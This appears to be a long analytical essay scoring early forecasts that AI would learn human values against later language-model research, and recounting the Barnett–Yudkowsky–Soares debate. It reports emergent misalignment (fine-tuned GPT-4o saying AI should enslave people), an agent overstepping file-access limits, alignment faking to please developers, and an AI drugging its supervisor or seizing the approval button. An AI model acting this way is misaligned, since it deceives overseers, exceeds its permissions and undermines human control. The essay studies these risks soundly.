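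Wentworth's current plan is to find a good alignment target among an AI's internal concepts, then redirect the AI's search for solutions towards it. One reader of *The Plan* objected that concepts such as love and humour depend on the kind of mind that has them, so they may be natural for people and not for AI. Another thought that values are spread untidily through a mind. He could not think of a small, lasting change to a person's brain that would make them devote their life to an unfamiliar mathematical problem. A third replied that people can easily imagine having different goals and plan for them almost as well as for their real ones, which suggests that the ability to plan is partly separate from the goals it serves. The second and third readers could both be right, since a person can briefly plan for an imagined goal without adopting it.

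People now also use the phrase "alignment by default" for a much stronger forecast. *Alignment will happen by default* argues from the behaviour of current models, including Anthropic's Claude Opus 3, which resists attempts to make it harmful. Wentworth's 10% estimate was for a narrower outcome, a system that pursues a basically correct model of human values. He had also said that such a system would be hard to distinguish from one that had only learned to appear to do so.

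## What language models learned from human data

Most of these forecasts could not be tested when they appeared. Researchers can now look inside language models, compare what they find with human judgements, and observe how the models behave. They can test the first two of the five claims together by studying a base model, which has learned only to predict text that people wrote. If the model groups things as people do, then human data contained the concepts and text prediction was enough to extract them.

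### Concepts from text alone

In *Human-like conceptual representations emerge from language prediction*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested whether language models could name an object from its description. They mainly used Llama 3 70B, a base model that Meta trained on more than 15 trillion tokens. Given a description such as "Earth's natural satellite", the model had to continue with the right word, here "moon". The descriptions covered 1,854 everyday objects, and each prompt began with worked examples about other objects. The model gave the exact word about 80% of the time with one example and about 89% with 24.

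A network could do well on this test by memorising dictionaries. Xu and colleagues tested for this by adding a false entry to the examples, which paired the description they were about to ask about with a meaningless symbol. When the false entry was the only example, the network copied the symbol. As they added correct entries for other objects, it gave the correct word more often. New descriptions of the same objects gave similar results, and scrambling the word order made the answers worse. The network may still have memorised some common definitions, but a lookup table would have kept returning the symbol.

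Naming an object is weaker evidence of having a concept than grouping the object with similar ones. The researchers therefore used the network's internal numbers at the end of each description, just before it produced the word, to predict how people had judged the same things. They did the same with word embeddings, the kind of evidence Sotala relied on in 2015.

| Match with human judgements | Llama 3 70B | Word embeddings |
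|---|---|---|
| Rating how similar two words are (rank correlation) | 0.78 | 0.46 |
| Picking the odd one out of three objects | 63% | 48% |
| Sorting objects into categories | 92% | 78% |

In the odd-one-out test, the network worked only from text, although people had looked at pictures. Guessing would give 33%. The network came close to the best achievable score, which the researchers estimated at about 68% because people are inconsistent.

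Word embeddings do worse partly because they give each word a single list of numbers, so "bat" has the same numbers whether it means the animal or the piece of sports equipment. They also tend to reflect association, which would put the word "coffee" close to "cup" although the two things are not alike.

The network's numbers also reflected finer distinctions. People had rated 52 combinations of category and feature, such as the speed and size of animals and the age of clothing. The median correlation between the network's ratings and theirs was 0.82, and the correlation was weakest for the age of clothing.

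These results support both claims for ordinary objects. The base model was trained only to predict text, with no labelled data. Xu and colleagues also tested 66 other open models, and larger ones generally did better, so scale mattered as well as the method.

The claim that AI learns from human data may describe future models less well. Ahmed, Birhane and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, reviewed 94 research papers and warned that researchers are replacing human annotators with synthetic data and language models that act as judges. These replacements still derive from human writing, but people no longer check each step.

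### Sotala's test on people in scanners

Sotala had proposed recording a person's brain activity and an AI's internal activity for the same concepts, then looking for a translation between them. Xu and colleagues did much of this. In an fMRI scanner, which measures activity in thousands of small volumes of the brain, three people had looked at pictures of the objects. For each volume, the researchers fitted a linear formula that predicts its activity from the network's numbers.

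The network's numbers predicted activity across much of the visual system, especially in regions that respond to particular categories, such as faces, bodies and places. They explained more of this activity than numbers derived from people's similarity judgements about the same objects.

Language models were weakest on colour, then on texture and shape. People who have been blind from birth also differ from sighted people in what they know about colour. Mahoney's remark about the blind person and the colour of the sky seems to apply to language models too, but being told the sky's colour does not supply everything that a sighted person's brain does with colour.

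Other groups have found similar matches. Freie Universität Berlin reported on a study of eight people who spent many hours in a scanner looking at images of scenes. Its researchers concluded that the visual system uses a code much like the numbers language models use to represent meaning.

In *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis*, Ramidi and Scharp (2026) review such work. One study they describe, which resembles the experiment by Shinkareva and colleagues that inspired Sotala, located brain regions that respond similarly to a concept whether it appears as a sentence, a word cloud or a picture. The study found that the arrangement of concepts in those regions matched that in 15 language and vision-language models.

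Some of the matches are weak. In another study from the review, electrodes recorded people's brain activity as they listened to stories. The recordings had a correlation of about 0.09 with an early language model and about 0.06 with simple word embeddings. Noise in brain recordings lowers any such correlation, but "the model aligns with the brain" can describe a very weak match.

Sotala wanted to translate from the brain to the AI. Xu and colleagues instead predicted brain activity from the AI, and counted a prediction as successful if it correlated with the real activity more than chance would allow. That is an easier standard than picking the right concept out of thousands. On the other hand, training AIs to predict text produced a good deal of resemblance to the brain, which Sotala had thought might require training them specifically for that purpose.

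So language models mostly pass his test for things that can be photographed. These studies did not include promises or excuses, and a scanner study of fairness would be harder in one way than a study of cats, because people disagree much more about what is fair than about what is a cat.

### Do different networks agree?

Xu and colleagues also found some support for Sotala and Cannell's argument that good learners end up with similar concepts. The models that did best at the reverse dictionary task arranged the objects in similar ways, while the weaker ones differed from the rest and from each other. But language models learn from heavily overlapping collections of text, which might explain the similarity.

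In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh and colleagues (2024) compared language models with networks that learned from pictures. They proposed that as networks grow and learn from more data, they converge on a shared representation of the world, whatever kind of data they learn from. They took 1,024 pictures from Wikipedia with their captions. For each picture and its caption, they found the ten pictures that a vision network placed nearest and the ten captions that a language model placed nearest, then counted how many of those captions belonged to those pictures. The overlap rose as the language models got better.

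Critics have since examined nearly every part of that measurement. In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) repeated it with far larger collections of items. For one pair of networks, the share of neighbours in common fell from 13.5% with 1,024 items to 0.8% with 15 million.

The size of the collection matters because ten neighbours out of 1,024 are about the nearest 1%, and in a small collection they may be nearest only because nothing closer is available. With millions of items, the vision network's nearest neighbour may be another car in the same pose, while the language model's may be another caption about the same model of car, so the two can differ even though both are sensible. When Koepke and colleagues also counted the nearest 1% in larger collections, agreement stayed stable. They concluded that the networks share broad categories but organise the detail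 inside them differently, and that neither stronger language models nor richer captions removed this difference.

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found a different flaw. Larger networks can look more alike by accident. Scores on many similarity measures rise when networks describe each item with more numbers, even if the networks have nothing in common. Researchers also usually compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best match. For two 40-layer networks, that means 1,600 comparisons, any of which could score high by chance.

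Their remedy is to shuffle the items, so that each picture goes with the wrong caption, and see what score chance produces. If *s* is the real score and *c* is a cut-off that shuffled data rarely exceed, the corrected score is

(s − c) / (1 − c)

or zero if *s* is below *c*. For example, a score of 0.30 with a cut-off of 0.20 becomes 0.125. After this correction, the trend towards convergence largely disappeared from measures that compare the whole arrangement of items. The overlap between neighbours survived, though the distances to those neighbours did not match.

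You, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, replied in September that Gröger and colleagues had changed two things at once, because the measures that lost their trend both covered the whole arrangement and depended on exact distances. Their paper compared the whole arrangement without relying on exact distances. For each network, they found the shortest set of links that joins all the items, then counted how many links the networks shared. This agreement remained after the correction and generally grew with the networks' capacity. Networks therefore increasingly agree about which things are related, both near and far, but agree much less about how closely they are related.

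The last part depends on how strictly one measures it. You and colleagues gave each shared link a weight of

e^(−|ln d₁ − ln d₂| / τ)

where d₁ and d₂ are its lengths in the two networks and τ sets the tolerance. If the lengths are 0.5 and 0.6, the weight is about 0.83 at their most tolerant setting (τ = 1) and practically zero at the middle one (τ = 0.01). Even a 1% difference in length loses almost two thirds of the weight at the middle setting. It would be surprising if networks trained on different data passed, so the gradual weakening as τ shrinks says more than the failure at the strict end.

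This partly supports Sotala and Cannell but does not resolve Yudkowsky's worry about the edges of concepts. Two systems could both group broken promises with lies and still place Ana's invitation excuse at different distances from her daughter's illness. But comparing text with pictures is a hard test, since a photograph of a car shows little about its make and a caption rarely includes its pose. People pass on moral concepts largely in words, so for those concepts the comparison that matters is between a language model and people.

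Ramidi and Scharp doubt that any of this agreement reflects a deeper level of reality, as the name "Platonic" suggests it does. They think it could come from the methods that produce the numbers, from the way human brains process information, or from conditions on Earth. Every picture in these collections is one that a person chose to take. Sotala conceded a similar point about word embeddings. The objection makes the agreement poor evidence about what a mind with no human data would learn, but it does not weaken the forecast that machines would learn human concepts from human data.

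### Judging right and wrong

In August 2020, Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues released ETHICS, the first large test of moral judgement for language models, in *Aligning AI With Shared Human Values*. It contains more than 130,000 examples about justice, well-being, duties, virtues and common-sense morality, such as short scenarios that people had marked as acceptable or wrong. The researchers fine-tuned several language models on part of the set and tested them on the rest. They found that the models had a "promising but incomplete" ability to predict basic ethical judgements, and that scores dropped on a harder selection of questions.

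ETHICS was a starting point, but it couldn't show whether networks form moral concepts without being trained to. Its networks had been trained on thousands of labelled answers, so their correct judgements might have come from the labels.

The gap between models and the public on questions like these has since become small, as Machidon and colleagues showed in their study of excuses. Fewer studies compare models with professional ethicists. In *AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise*, Dillion, Mondal and colleagues (2025) asked Americans to rate advice from OpenAI's GPT-4o and from The Ethicist, a New York Times column. Participants rated the model's advice as slightly more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct.

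That result measures readers' impressions of the advice, and fine-tuning on human ratings trains a model to make a good impression. Drexler hoped that a machine could learn from advice columns, and he also warned about appealing advice. Both points apply here, and the ratings don't show whether the model learned to give good advice or only appealing advice.

All these models had either seen labelled answers or been fine-tuned before the test. Probing studies of base models are still the best evidence of what pre-training produces by itself, even though they set a low bar.

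### Whose values the text contained

The writing of base models also gives some evidence of the moral content they learned. For *The ghost in the machine speaks with an American accent*, Johnson, Dias Duran and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-3 to summarize laws, speeches and philosophical works from several countries. They did this in 2021, before OpenAI had trained the model extensively to follow instructions. One summary presented Australia's firearms policy as a threat to liberty. Another turned a feminist argument by Simone de Beauvoir into dating advice that assumed men and women have fixed natures. A third turned Angela Merkel's humanitarian appeal about refugees into a case for controlling immigration.

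GPT-3 learned to frame gun laws as a threat to liberty during pre-training, though nobody at OpenAI had set out to teach it that. This is evidence that moral attitudes form without being planned. The attitudes were those of the people who wrote most of the training data, which was over 93% English and drawn largely from American sources. Johnson and colleagues point out that sayings carry values too. Australians speak of "tall poppies" to express suspicion of people who flaunt their success, while Americans say that the squeaky wheel gets the grease.

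The study is exploratory. The researchers chose the texts and interpreted the summaries themselves. Partway through, they noticed that the responses had improved, so the model was changing during the study. Nobody can repeat the tests because the original model no longer exists.

Another explanation for the summaries is that when a weak model loses track of a text, it will fall back on whatever people most often write about the topic, and English speakers write a great deal about guns and liberty. The summaries of United Nations and UNESCO documents preserved the original values better. Johnson and colleagues suggest that language negotiated by many countries is harder to distort, but such documents are also repetitive and widely copied, which would make them easier for a model to continue correctly.

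Later models show a similar cultural bias. Tao, Viberg and colleagues (2024), in *Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models*, put questions from international surveys to five OpenAI models and found that the answers resembled those of people in English-speaking and Protestant European countries. When they told the models to answer as someone from a particular country, the newer models' answers moved closer to the real ones for 71–81% of countries and territories. So the models had learned something about other people's values from their training text, but their answers reflected it only when prompted.

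The uneven mix of writers in the training data mostly narrows, rather than refutes, the claim that language models learned moral concepts nobody planned to teach them. Moral views that people in most places share, such as disapproval of cruelty, are likely to be well represented in any large collection of text. Where people differ, a model's default view comes from whoever wrote the most. Russell foresaw part of this problem when he listed differences between places among the difficulties of learning values from human behaviour.

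### Pointing with examples and asking in words

The easy-access claim requires that a model's moral concepts can be put to use. One way to do this is to show the model what someone prefers and let it work out why. According to Ahmed and colleagues, AI alignment research mostly takes a similar approach, since most of the papers they reviewed never define values and use "preferences" instead.

In *Deep Value Benchmark*, Ashkinaze, Shen and colleagues (2025) tested whether language models can infer a user's values from their preferences. In their example, a healthcare assistant's user always picks doctors who take time to explain the options, and all of these doctors happen to be in family medicine. An assistant that has learned the user's value will recommend doctors in any specialty who explain well, while one that has learned the coincidental pattern will recommend family doctors.

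They built this coincidence into thousands of invented choices. Each option combined a deep value with a shallow feature. The deep values were moral duties and social values, such as justice, avoiding harm and tradition. The shallow features were matters of taste, such as formal or informal language. In the examples, a user might always choose a formal option that avoided harm over an informal one that was just. The test question swapped the features, so the model had to predict whether the same user would choose an informal option that avoided harm or a formal one that was just.

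In the *Deep Value Benchmark*, nine models gave about 105,000 answers and predicted the choice that fitted the underlying value 30% of the time, below the 50% expected by chance. All nine scored below chance, and larger models did slightly worse than smaller ones. The rate was about the same with 4, 20 or 40 examples. In follow-up experiments, telling the models to go by the underlying value raised the rate to 33%. Having them reason step by step before answering lowered it to 25%, partly because their reasoning focused on surface features.

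Unsurprisingly, more examples didn't help, because the value and the surface feature predicted every example equally well. Only the models' inductive bias could determine which rule they learned, and it favoured the surface feature. The experiment is an instance of Yudkowsky's counting argument.

The result has several caveats. Ashkinaze and colleagues deliberately built a worst case, since in life a person's tastes and values favor different choices often enough to distinguish them. They also concede that it is not always reasonable to predict the choice that fits the value, since someone who has picked formal language forty times may well do so again. People who took part in the checks chose the option that fitted the value in 91% of cases, but the researchers had told them what the user valued, so it is unclear how well people would do from the choices alone. The nine models date from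 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may have a different bias.

When the researchers gave the models the same kind of information by naming the values that the options embodied, the models identified those values accurately. But they mostly failed to infer from a user's choices that the user cared about justice or harm. Examples were thus a less reliable way to invoke a model's moral concepts than words, which is nearly the reverse of what the early forecasters assumed. Hibbard and Sotala thought people would have to teach by example because they could not write definitions. Neither expected that people could invoke a concept such as fairness in a machine just by naming it.

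Some values scored less badly than others. Tradition reached 51%, and universalism, a concern for everyone's welfare, scored 42%. Fidelity, which covers keeping promises in the philosopher W. D. Ross's list of duties, was among the lowest.

### Harmful characters from the same library

Light fine-tuning can bring out harmful behaviour as well as good judgement. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for help with a program and the assistant supplies code with security holes, without mentioning them. The examples contained nothing about morality. The researchers then asked the model unrelated questions, for instance about its wishes or its view of humans. On a selected set of questions, it gave harmful or hostile answers about 20% of the time, including that AI should enslave people. The original model never did so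 on these questions. The fine-tuned model's rate was lower on a wider set.

The same code had no such effect when the user in the examples asked for insecure code to use in a computer security class. The other answers therefore changed because of what the code implied about its author, rather than because of the code itself. Someone who gives a stranger insecure code without warning them is probably malicious, and a network that has learned to predict people from their writing will give more probability to other things a malicious person would write.

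In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI identified a direction inside the network that strongly controlled the harmful behaviour. In pre-training text, this direction was most active on quotations from morally questionable characters. Further training on a few hundred harmless examples restored the model's ordinary behaviour.

These findings fit the view of Marks and colleagues that pre-training teaches a network to write as many different characters, and that later training selects among them. They also suggest that the concepts were there beforehand, since GPT-4o could hardly have learned what a villain thinks about humanity from six thousand pieces of code. It learned that from novels, films and forum arguments. Drexler and Russell hoped a machine would learn about kindness from the same kinds of sources.

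In the experiments of Ashkinaze and colleagues, models that saw a user's choices in a prompt followed surface features and missed the values behind the choices. By contrast, the model fine-tuned on insecure code went beyond surface features and learned something like a character. The two experiments don't contradict each other, because they differ in many ways, including that only the fine-tuning changed the network's parameters. But together they make it hard to predict which of the rules that fit some examples a language model will follow. Developers who want to draw out a model's better judgement with a small amount of fine-tuning need to be able to predict this.

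### Acting on what they can say

Xu and colleagues note that language models produce text one token at a time and do not necessarily use their concept representations to do it. So a concept that researchers can find inside a network may not affect what the network writes. The economic games described earlier showed the same gap between the concepts a model represents and how it behaves.

The gap matters more when a model acts on someone's behalf. Ahmed and colleagues list unauthorised actions by AI agents among the harms that current models cause, along with toxic speech and invented facts.

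Staying within one's authority is an everyday moral concept that people teach new employees in their first week. A model that can advise an employee about overstepping can still exceed its own authority. Suppose a company lets a model tidy its files but puts the payroll records off limits, and the model respects the limit in most tests but breaks it in a few. The company could not tell from these results whether the model misjudged where the limit lay or crossed a limit it had represented correctly. Strictly speaking, only the second would be a failure to adopt the value, though the difference may not matter much to someone who has given the model access to their files.

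## Who foresaw which part

The table below gives the marks for thirteen forecasts in order of date, with Bender and Koller's opposite forecast last. Several people wrote about the subject more than once, and each row covers only their earliest work. Hibbard's marks are therefore for his 2001 plan, not his 2012 dialogue with Muehlhauser, and Christiano's are for his 2014 essay on approval. "Partly" means "partly stated".

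| Forecaster | Date | Stated confidence | Human data | Text prediction | Unplanned moral concepts | Easy access | Adoption |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hibbard | 2001 | None given | Stated | Absent | Absent | Absent | Stated |
| Davis | 2014 | "One of the easier problems facing AI" | Partly | Absent | Partly | Stated | Partly |
| Christiano | 2014 | Cautiously optimistic | Partly | Absent | Absent | Partly | Partly |
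| Loosemore | 2014 | No number, but firm | Partly | Absent | Partly | Absent | Partly |
| Russell | 2015 | Possible in principle, not easy | Stated | Absent | Absent | Absent | Partly |
| Sotala | April 2015 | "Mildly suggestive" evidence | Stated | Partly | Partly | Absent | Absent |
| Cannell | April 2015 | "Beyond just a hypothesis" | Stated | Absent | Partly | Partly | Partly |
| Goertzel | 2016 | Very likely, on conditions | Stated | Absent | Absent | Absent | Stated |
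| Leike and colleagues | 2018 | An explicit assumption, no number | Stated | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly |
| Drexler | January 2019 | None given | Stated | Partly | Absent | Partly | Partly |
| Shah | 2019 | Probably | Absent | Absent | Partly | Absent | Absent |
| Wentworth | August 2020 | 70% for the concept, about 10% for adoption | Partly | Partly | Stated | Partly | Partly |
| Bender and Koller | 2020 | "A priori no way to learn meaning" | Absent | Denied | Absent | Denied | Absent |

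Seven of the thirteen forecasters in the table stated that machines would get human concepts from data that people produce. Only Wentworth stated that machines would learn moral concepts without anyone planning it, and only Davis stated that the learned concepts would be easy to access. Nobody stated that this learning would come from predicting text. Mahoney came closest, but he wrote about compression and never considered whether a machine would pick up morality from the text it compressed.

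### The close calls

Most of the arguable marks are in the adoption column, because most of these people were proposing a design and hoping it would work. A proposal counts as "stated" only if the writer asserted that the resulting machine would act on what it had learned. Hibbard asserted this. Goertzel said the machine very likely would, if people taught it consistently and it had little computing power to spare. He offered this as a thesis to examine, so a strict grader would lower his mark to "partly stated". That would be reasonable, but the thesis is almost the same as the adoption claim, and its limit to systems at or below the human level does not conflict with the claim.

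Christiano, Russell, Drexler, and Leike and colleagues all described machines that would act on human judgements and ways this could fail. Christiano warned in the same essay that an agent trained on approval might not keep seeking it. He was not necessarily denying adoption, because his warning was about one way of building the agent and he hoped for better ways.

Davis is rated "stated" on easy access because he proposed giving a machine one English instruction and letting it work out the meaning from biographies. He conceded that this would require an AI with very powerful understanding. A grader who thinks that concession withdraws most of the forecast would rate him "partly stated". His rating on human data is lower because he never explained how the machine would come to understand the biographies.

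Leike and colleagues made the only forecast from before GPT-2 with a mark in every column. Four of those marks rest on short passages in a long paper. The one for text prediction, for example, is based on a brief mention of pre-training on films and prose. A grader who counted only a writer's main expectation would cut their row to a single "stated" for human data.

Shah spoke of the features that powerful systems would share with people, not of morality in particular. He gets "partly stated" on unplanned moral concepts because it takes only one more inference to get from features in general to moral ones. Someone who thinks that shared features like wheels and floppy ears tell us nothing about fairness would leave Shah's row empty. The case for Loosemore is stronger, because he claimed that a network of weak constraints would recognise manipulation as unfriendly without anyone anticipating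 the case.

Bender and Koller plainly denied the text-prediction claim. They also denied easy access, since the octopus in their thought experiment fails when someone asks it for advice in plain words. They are marked "absent" on moral concepts because they wrote nothing about morality and allowed that the octopus could learn which words are interchangeable, which is a way of grouping things. Another grader might mark them "denied", since a system with no meanings has no moral meanings either.

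### Two rows in full

Sotala's row covers his post of 14 April 2015. In it he made the human-data claim, arguing that people's feedback contains the structure of how they see the world and that a network can extract it. He called the evidence "mildly suggestive", which makes his claim less confident but does not change the mark.

He gets "partly stated" on text prediction. His best evidence was word embeddings, so he knew that models could learn human concepts from human text, but he did not suggest that anyone would reach advanced AI by training larger networks on text. A stricter grader would write "absent", because the claim was surprising mostly for the step he left out.

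The word embeddings had picked up relationships that nobody trained them to find. He therefore gets the same "partly stated" rating as Shah on unplanned moral concepts, although he later applied for money to teach moral concepts deliberately. Easy access is "absent" because he imagined people teaching an AI a concept, by telling it which actions counted as leaving its box, rather than using one it already had. Adoption is "absent" too, since the post is about whether an AI's concepts would match ours and does not discuss its motives.

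Wentworth's row looks much fuller. He gets "partly stated" on human data because he expected any capable predictor to find the same summaries of the world, whoever had produced its data. He gets the same mark on text prediction because he wrote about predictive networks in general, which include text predictors. He stated the claim about unplanned moral concepts and gave it a 70% probability. His later comments about what the 70% covered do not change the mark. Easy access is "partly stated" because a concept that is simple to locate still needs feedback to bring it into use, and he gave that step only a 10–20% chance.

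He described training on prediction first and rough human feedback afterwards, which is close to how developers now train assistants. That sequence was already public from Ziegler and colleagues' work and the GPT-3 paper. He deserves credit instead for the moral claim, which neither paper had tested.

Wentworth gave numbers, so his forecasts can be scored with the formula used for word predictions, log₂(1/p), where lower is better. He gave a 70% chance that unplanned moral concepts would form as he described, which scores 0.51 bits if they did and 1.74 if they did not. A 50% forecast scores 1 bit either way. He gave adoption a 10% chance, which scores 0.15 bits if it fails and 3.32 if it holds. People who cite him as having foreseen alignment by default are crediting him with an outcome he thought would probably not happen.

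### Why credit is unreliable

These rows are not a random sample. People still discuss the twelve optimists because language models made them look right, and hardly anyone collects the failed forecasts of the same years. If 200 researchers had each answered yes or no to the five claims by tossing a coin, about six (200 ÷ 32) would have been right about all five by chance.

A forecaster who wrote loosely, for example that machines "will understand what we want", can also get credit for several of the five claims without having said which ones they meant.

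Memory is a poor guide to who predicted what. In January 2026, a commenter on *MIRI's 2025 Fundraiser* corrected an account of exchanges with Yudkowsky and his colleague Rob Bensinger from about 2016 to 2018. After rereading the old comments, the commenter found that important details were wrong and asked readers to treat the account as unreliable.

A forecaster can also be right about the result but wrong about the cause, and Cannell's case shows how hard it is to tell. In a discussion after the release of GPT-4, he wrote that he had argued in 2015 that brains and artificial networks are essentially the same kind of system, and that every year since had brought more evidence for this. He also said he had predicted the gains from scale that OpenAI later demonstrated, and he called language models "extremely human, not alien at all".

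Cannell's row supports part of this. In 2015 he expected machines to share human concepts, and he was more confident of it than Sotala. His reason was that good learners converge on one best solution. In the later discussion he repeated this reason and added that a network trained on human writing is in effect a copy of the brains that produced it. Sotala had raised this second point as an objection to his own evidence, but Cannell treats it as good news. If training on human writing explains the likeness between machine and human concepts, the likeness is not evidence that good learners converge, because it doesn't show what learners would do without human data. Cannell is also marked "absent" for text prediction, because his 2015 comments treat language as a part attached to an agent.

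One reader objected that Cannell's argument would also apply to a perfect predictor with unlimited computing power. It could learn from the same data with the same objective, the reader said, but nobody would expect it to think like a person. Cannell answered that such a predictor would end up recreating human brains inside itself. The reader replied that people don't understand each other by running exact simulations, so a machine that did would still be very unlike us.

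Another reader asked about alien children raised on Earth with television and the internet. Cannell thought they would grow up mostly as earthlings in alien bodies, provided their brains were about the size of ours and had evolved similarly. Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom would have been less sure, because they thought children learn about sharing partly from inherited tendencies.

Cannell claimed only that training on human thought passes on human values to varying degrees, which gives developers some control through their choice of data. That fits his "partly stated" rating for adoption. He did not claim that this makes AI safe. People have much the same brains and still fight each other, and he noted that two agents with identical models of the world but different rewards might kill each other.

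A short post from 2020, written in the excitement over GPT-3, would score better than any row in the table. It argued that GPT-3 had made "paperclip maximizer" disasters, in which a powerful AI pursues a goal such as making paperclips without a good model of what people want, fairly easy to avoid. The post proposed that an AI should consult a simulated person before acting, for example by asking whether Jean-Luc Picard, the starship captain from *Star Trek*, would approve of turning everything into paperclips. This might not find the best action, but it could rule out terrible ones without anyone having to write down a theory of ethics.

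This forecast counts as "stated" on human data, text prediction and easy access. It counts as "partly stated" on unplanned moral concepts, because the author called it "quite conceivable" that a model could simulate ethical decisions, and on adoption, because the author proposed consulting Picard. But the author had already seen GPT-3, so the three "stated" ratings show little foresight. The idea was also not new, since Davis had proposed consulting admirable dead people in 2014, when no machine could have done it.

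The only commenter objected to the definition. In the usual version, the AI can model people well, but nobody knows how to make it care. So GPT-3 might have ruled out the author's paperclip scenario but not the usual one.

### Barnett, Yudkowsky and Soares

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, also of MIRI, have no rows in the table, but people have argued more about what language models imply for their views than for anyone else's. In October 2023 Matthew Barnett, who studies AI progress, argued that the two should become more optimistic. He distinguished three things a machine might do: understand what people value, make that understanding usable by giving people an explicit judgement of how good any outcome is, and care about those outcomes. Barnett agreed that MIRI had never doubted the first and that nobody had solved the third. He disagreed with MIRI about the second, which its writers called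 value identification and which is close to the easy-access claim.

Barnett quoted Soares, who wrote in 2016 that safely extracting preferences from a model of a person "would be no easy task". In a 2017 talk, Soares used the scene from *Fantasia* in which Mickey Mouse orders a magic broom to fill a cauldron and it floods the room, which he called fairly realistic for fiction about AI. Barnett pointed out that GPT-4 mostly does what people mean and answers moral questions about as well as an ordinary person. He expected developers to be able to ask a later model whether an outcome was good, and to use its answers as the value function that MIRI had found hard to specify.

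Yudkowsky replied that since 1996 he had never thought a superintelligence would have trouble predicting what people approve of. In his view, the difficulty was giving it the right preferences, which the complexity of human wishes made harder. He said good prediction would help only as much as smooth ball bearings would help someone build a perpetual motion machine. He admitted that MIRI had not expected GPT-4, and said this was why its older essays did not guard against Barnett's reading. Barnett answered that he had explicitly agreed about superintelligence and that Yudkowsky was replying to someone else's argument.

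A third participant put Barnett's case in terms of message length. If human values are complicated, describing them to a machine takes a very long message, but "ask GPT what's good" is very short. A defender of MIRI answered that "dial a random number and ask whoever picks up" is just as short, and nobody thinks it solves anything. Others objected that a person on the telephone lacks context and is slower than the AI, while a language model could be part of the same system and have access to all the same information. This answers the telephone example well, but it concerns the quality of the advice, not whether the system would follow it.

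*Why would we expect the first thing to be so hard compared* answers a reader who asked why preferences should be harder to instil in an AI than beliefs if the AI can already describe those preferences. It argues that an AI's experience of the world will correct its false beliefs but not its wrong preferences. An AI that reasons badly about chemistry will do badly on other tasks too, so almost any demanding training will push it to improve. But an AI that cares nothing for human welfare can predict how planets and economies behave as well as one that does.

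Another reader objected that developers choose what training punishes, so they can punish bad conduct as reliably as mistakes in chemistry. The defender replied that training treats a system that wants what its developers want the same as one that wants something else but has worked out that pleasing them serves its purpose.

Soares replied that the hard part had always been finding concepts that stay good when a very powerful system pursues them as far as it can. In his view, a system could know to call an ambulance when a woman is in labour and the car has a flat tyre, and answer moral dilemmas as well as a person does, without having found such concepts. He thought ordinary people cannot find them directly either, though careful ones could point a machine at their own considered judgement.

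Barnett asked for a prediction of something people could do that models would not manage by, say, 2028. Soares suggested training a model only on text from before 1990 and asking it what superintelligent machines should do. He did not expect it to invent indirect schemes like the ones his community had proposed. He conceded that this experiment tests the relevant ability only tangentially.

Much of this makes more sense if "human values" has two meanings, as a reader of the exchange suggested. Barnett meant what people say when asked what they value or would do. MIRI's writers often meant something like coherent extrapolated volition, Yudkowsky's term for what people would want if they knew more and had thought for longer. GPT-4 can supply the first, but the second requires new moral thinking, which the reader expected to be about as hard as original science. Wei Dai had made the same distinction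 in 2015, when he said he did not know his own values for worlds nobody had lived in.

Barnett accepted the distinction but did not think it settled the matter. Yudkowsky had also advised building limited systems first, such as one that cures cancer without harming anyone, and had still called specifying such a task very hard. The ordinary meaning of human values is mostly enough for specifying a task like that.

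Under the grading rule, Soares's 2016 sentence counts as a denial of easy access, because a reader at the time would have taken it to mean that getting usable preferences out of a model was difficult. That forecast looks wrong for everyday moral questions. The same paper's abstract also warns that a machine able to understand its designers' intentions "would not necessarily act as intended". GPT-4's good answers do not refute this claim that machines won't automatically adopt the intentions they understand. One MIRI defender recalled predicting, in late 2021 or early 2022, that moral questions would be no harder for language models than other questions. GPT-3 had been out for more than a year by then, so this is weak evidence of what MIRI expected in 2016.

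### What they have said since

In May 2024, the argument turned to Yudkowsky's 2007 essay *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*, in which he imagined a device called the Outcome Pump that makes a specified outcome happen. A user whose mother is trapped in a burning building tells it to increase the mother's distance from the building's centre. The gas main explodes and throws her body into the air. If the user forbids explosions, she falls from a window and breaks her neck. Yudkowsky concluded that no wish is safe unless it contains the whole of human morality. In his 2024 note, he says that the essay is about how much has to go into a superintelligence's preferences, not about what AI can predict or understand, and that the device in the story is not an AI.

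Barnett replied that he disputed how people had used the story, not the story itself. He thought that once developers had a function that judges outcomes well, they would have the simpler job of making an AI care about it. Yudkowsky answered that the function has to exist physically somewhere, perhaps as a person pressing a button, and a capable AI would discover that drugging the person or seizing the button works just as well. Hibbard's plan had failed for a similar reason. Barnett expected supervisors to stay in control, partly because judging an action is usually easier than thinking of it.

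Other readers doubted that complexity mattered as much as either side assumed. If an AI's goal were more or less random, a goal that takes N bits to specify would have roughly a 1 in 2ᴺ chance of appearing. At 20 bits that is about one in a million, so even simple goals would be unlikely to appear by chance.

In the 2023 discussion, someone had also pointed out that a better model of the world makes every goal shorter to describe, including the unwanted ones. Suppose, with invented numbers, that human values take 300 bits to specify in a weak model and 40 in a strong one, while a rival goal that does equally well in training takes 290 and then 30. Because the gap is 10 bits in both cases, training that favours short descriptions would still be about a thousand times more likely to produce the rival. On this view, Barnett's short message is good news only if the unwanted goals take a longer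 message to specify.

Neither side has changed its view much. Yudkowsky and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in 2025. On the book's website, *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?* argues that a few humanlike drives would not be enough, because flourishing people are not the most efficient solution to most problems. When Spencer, the host of the podcast Clearer Thinking, asked Soares why helpful chatbots should not give us hope, Soares answered with the book's comparison to human evolution. Barnett, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu criticized the book in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, which is listed in 80,000 Hours' *If anyone builds it, does everyone die?*

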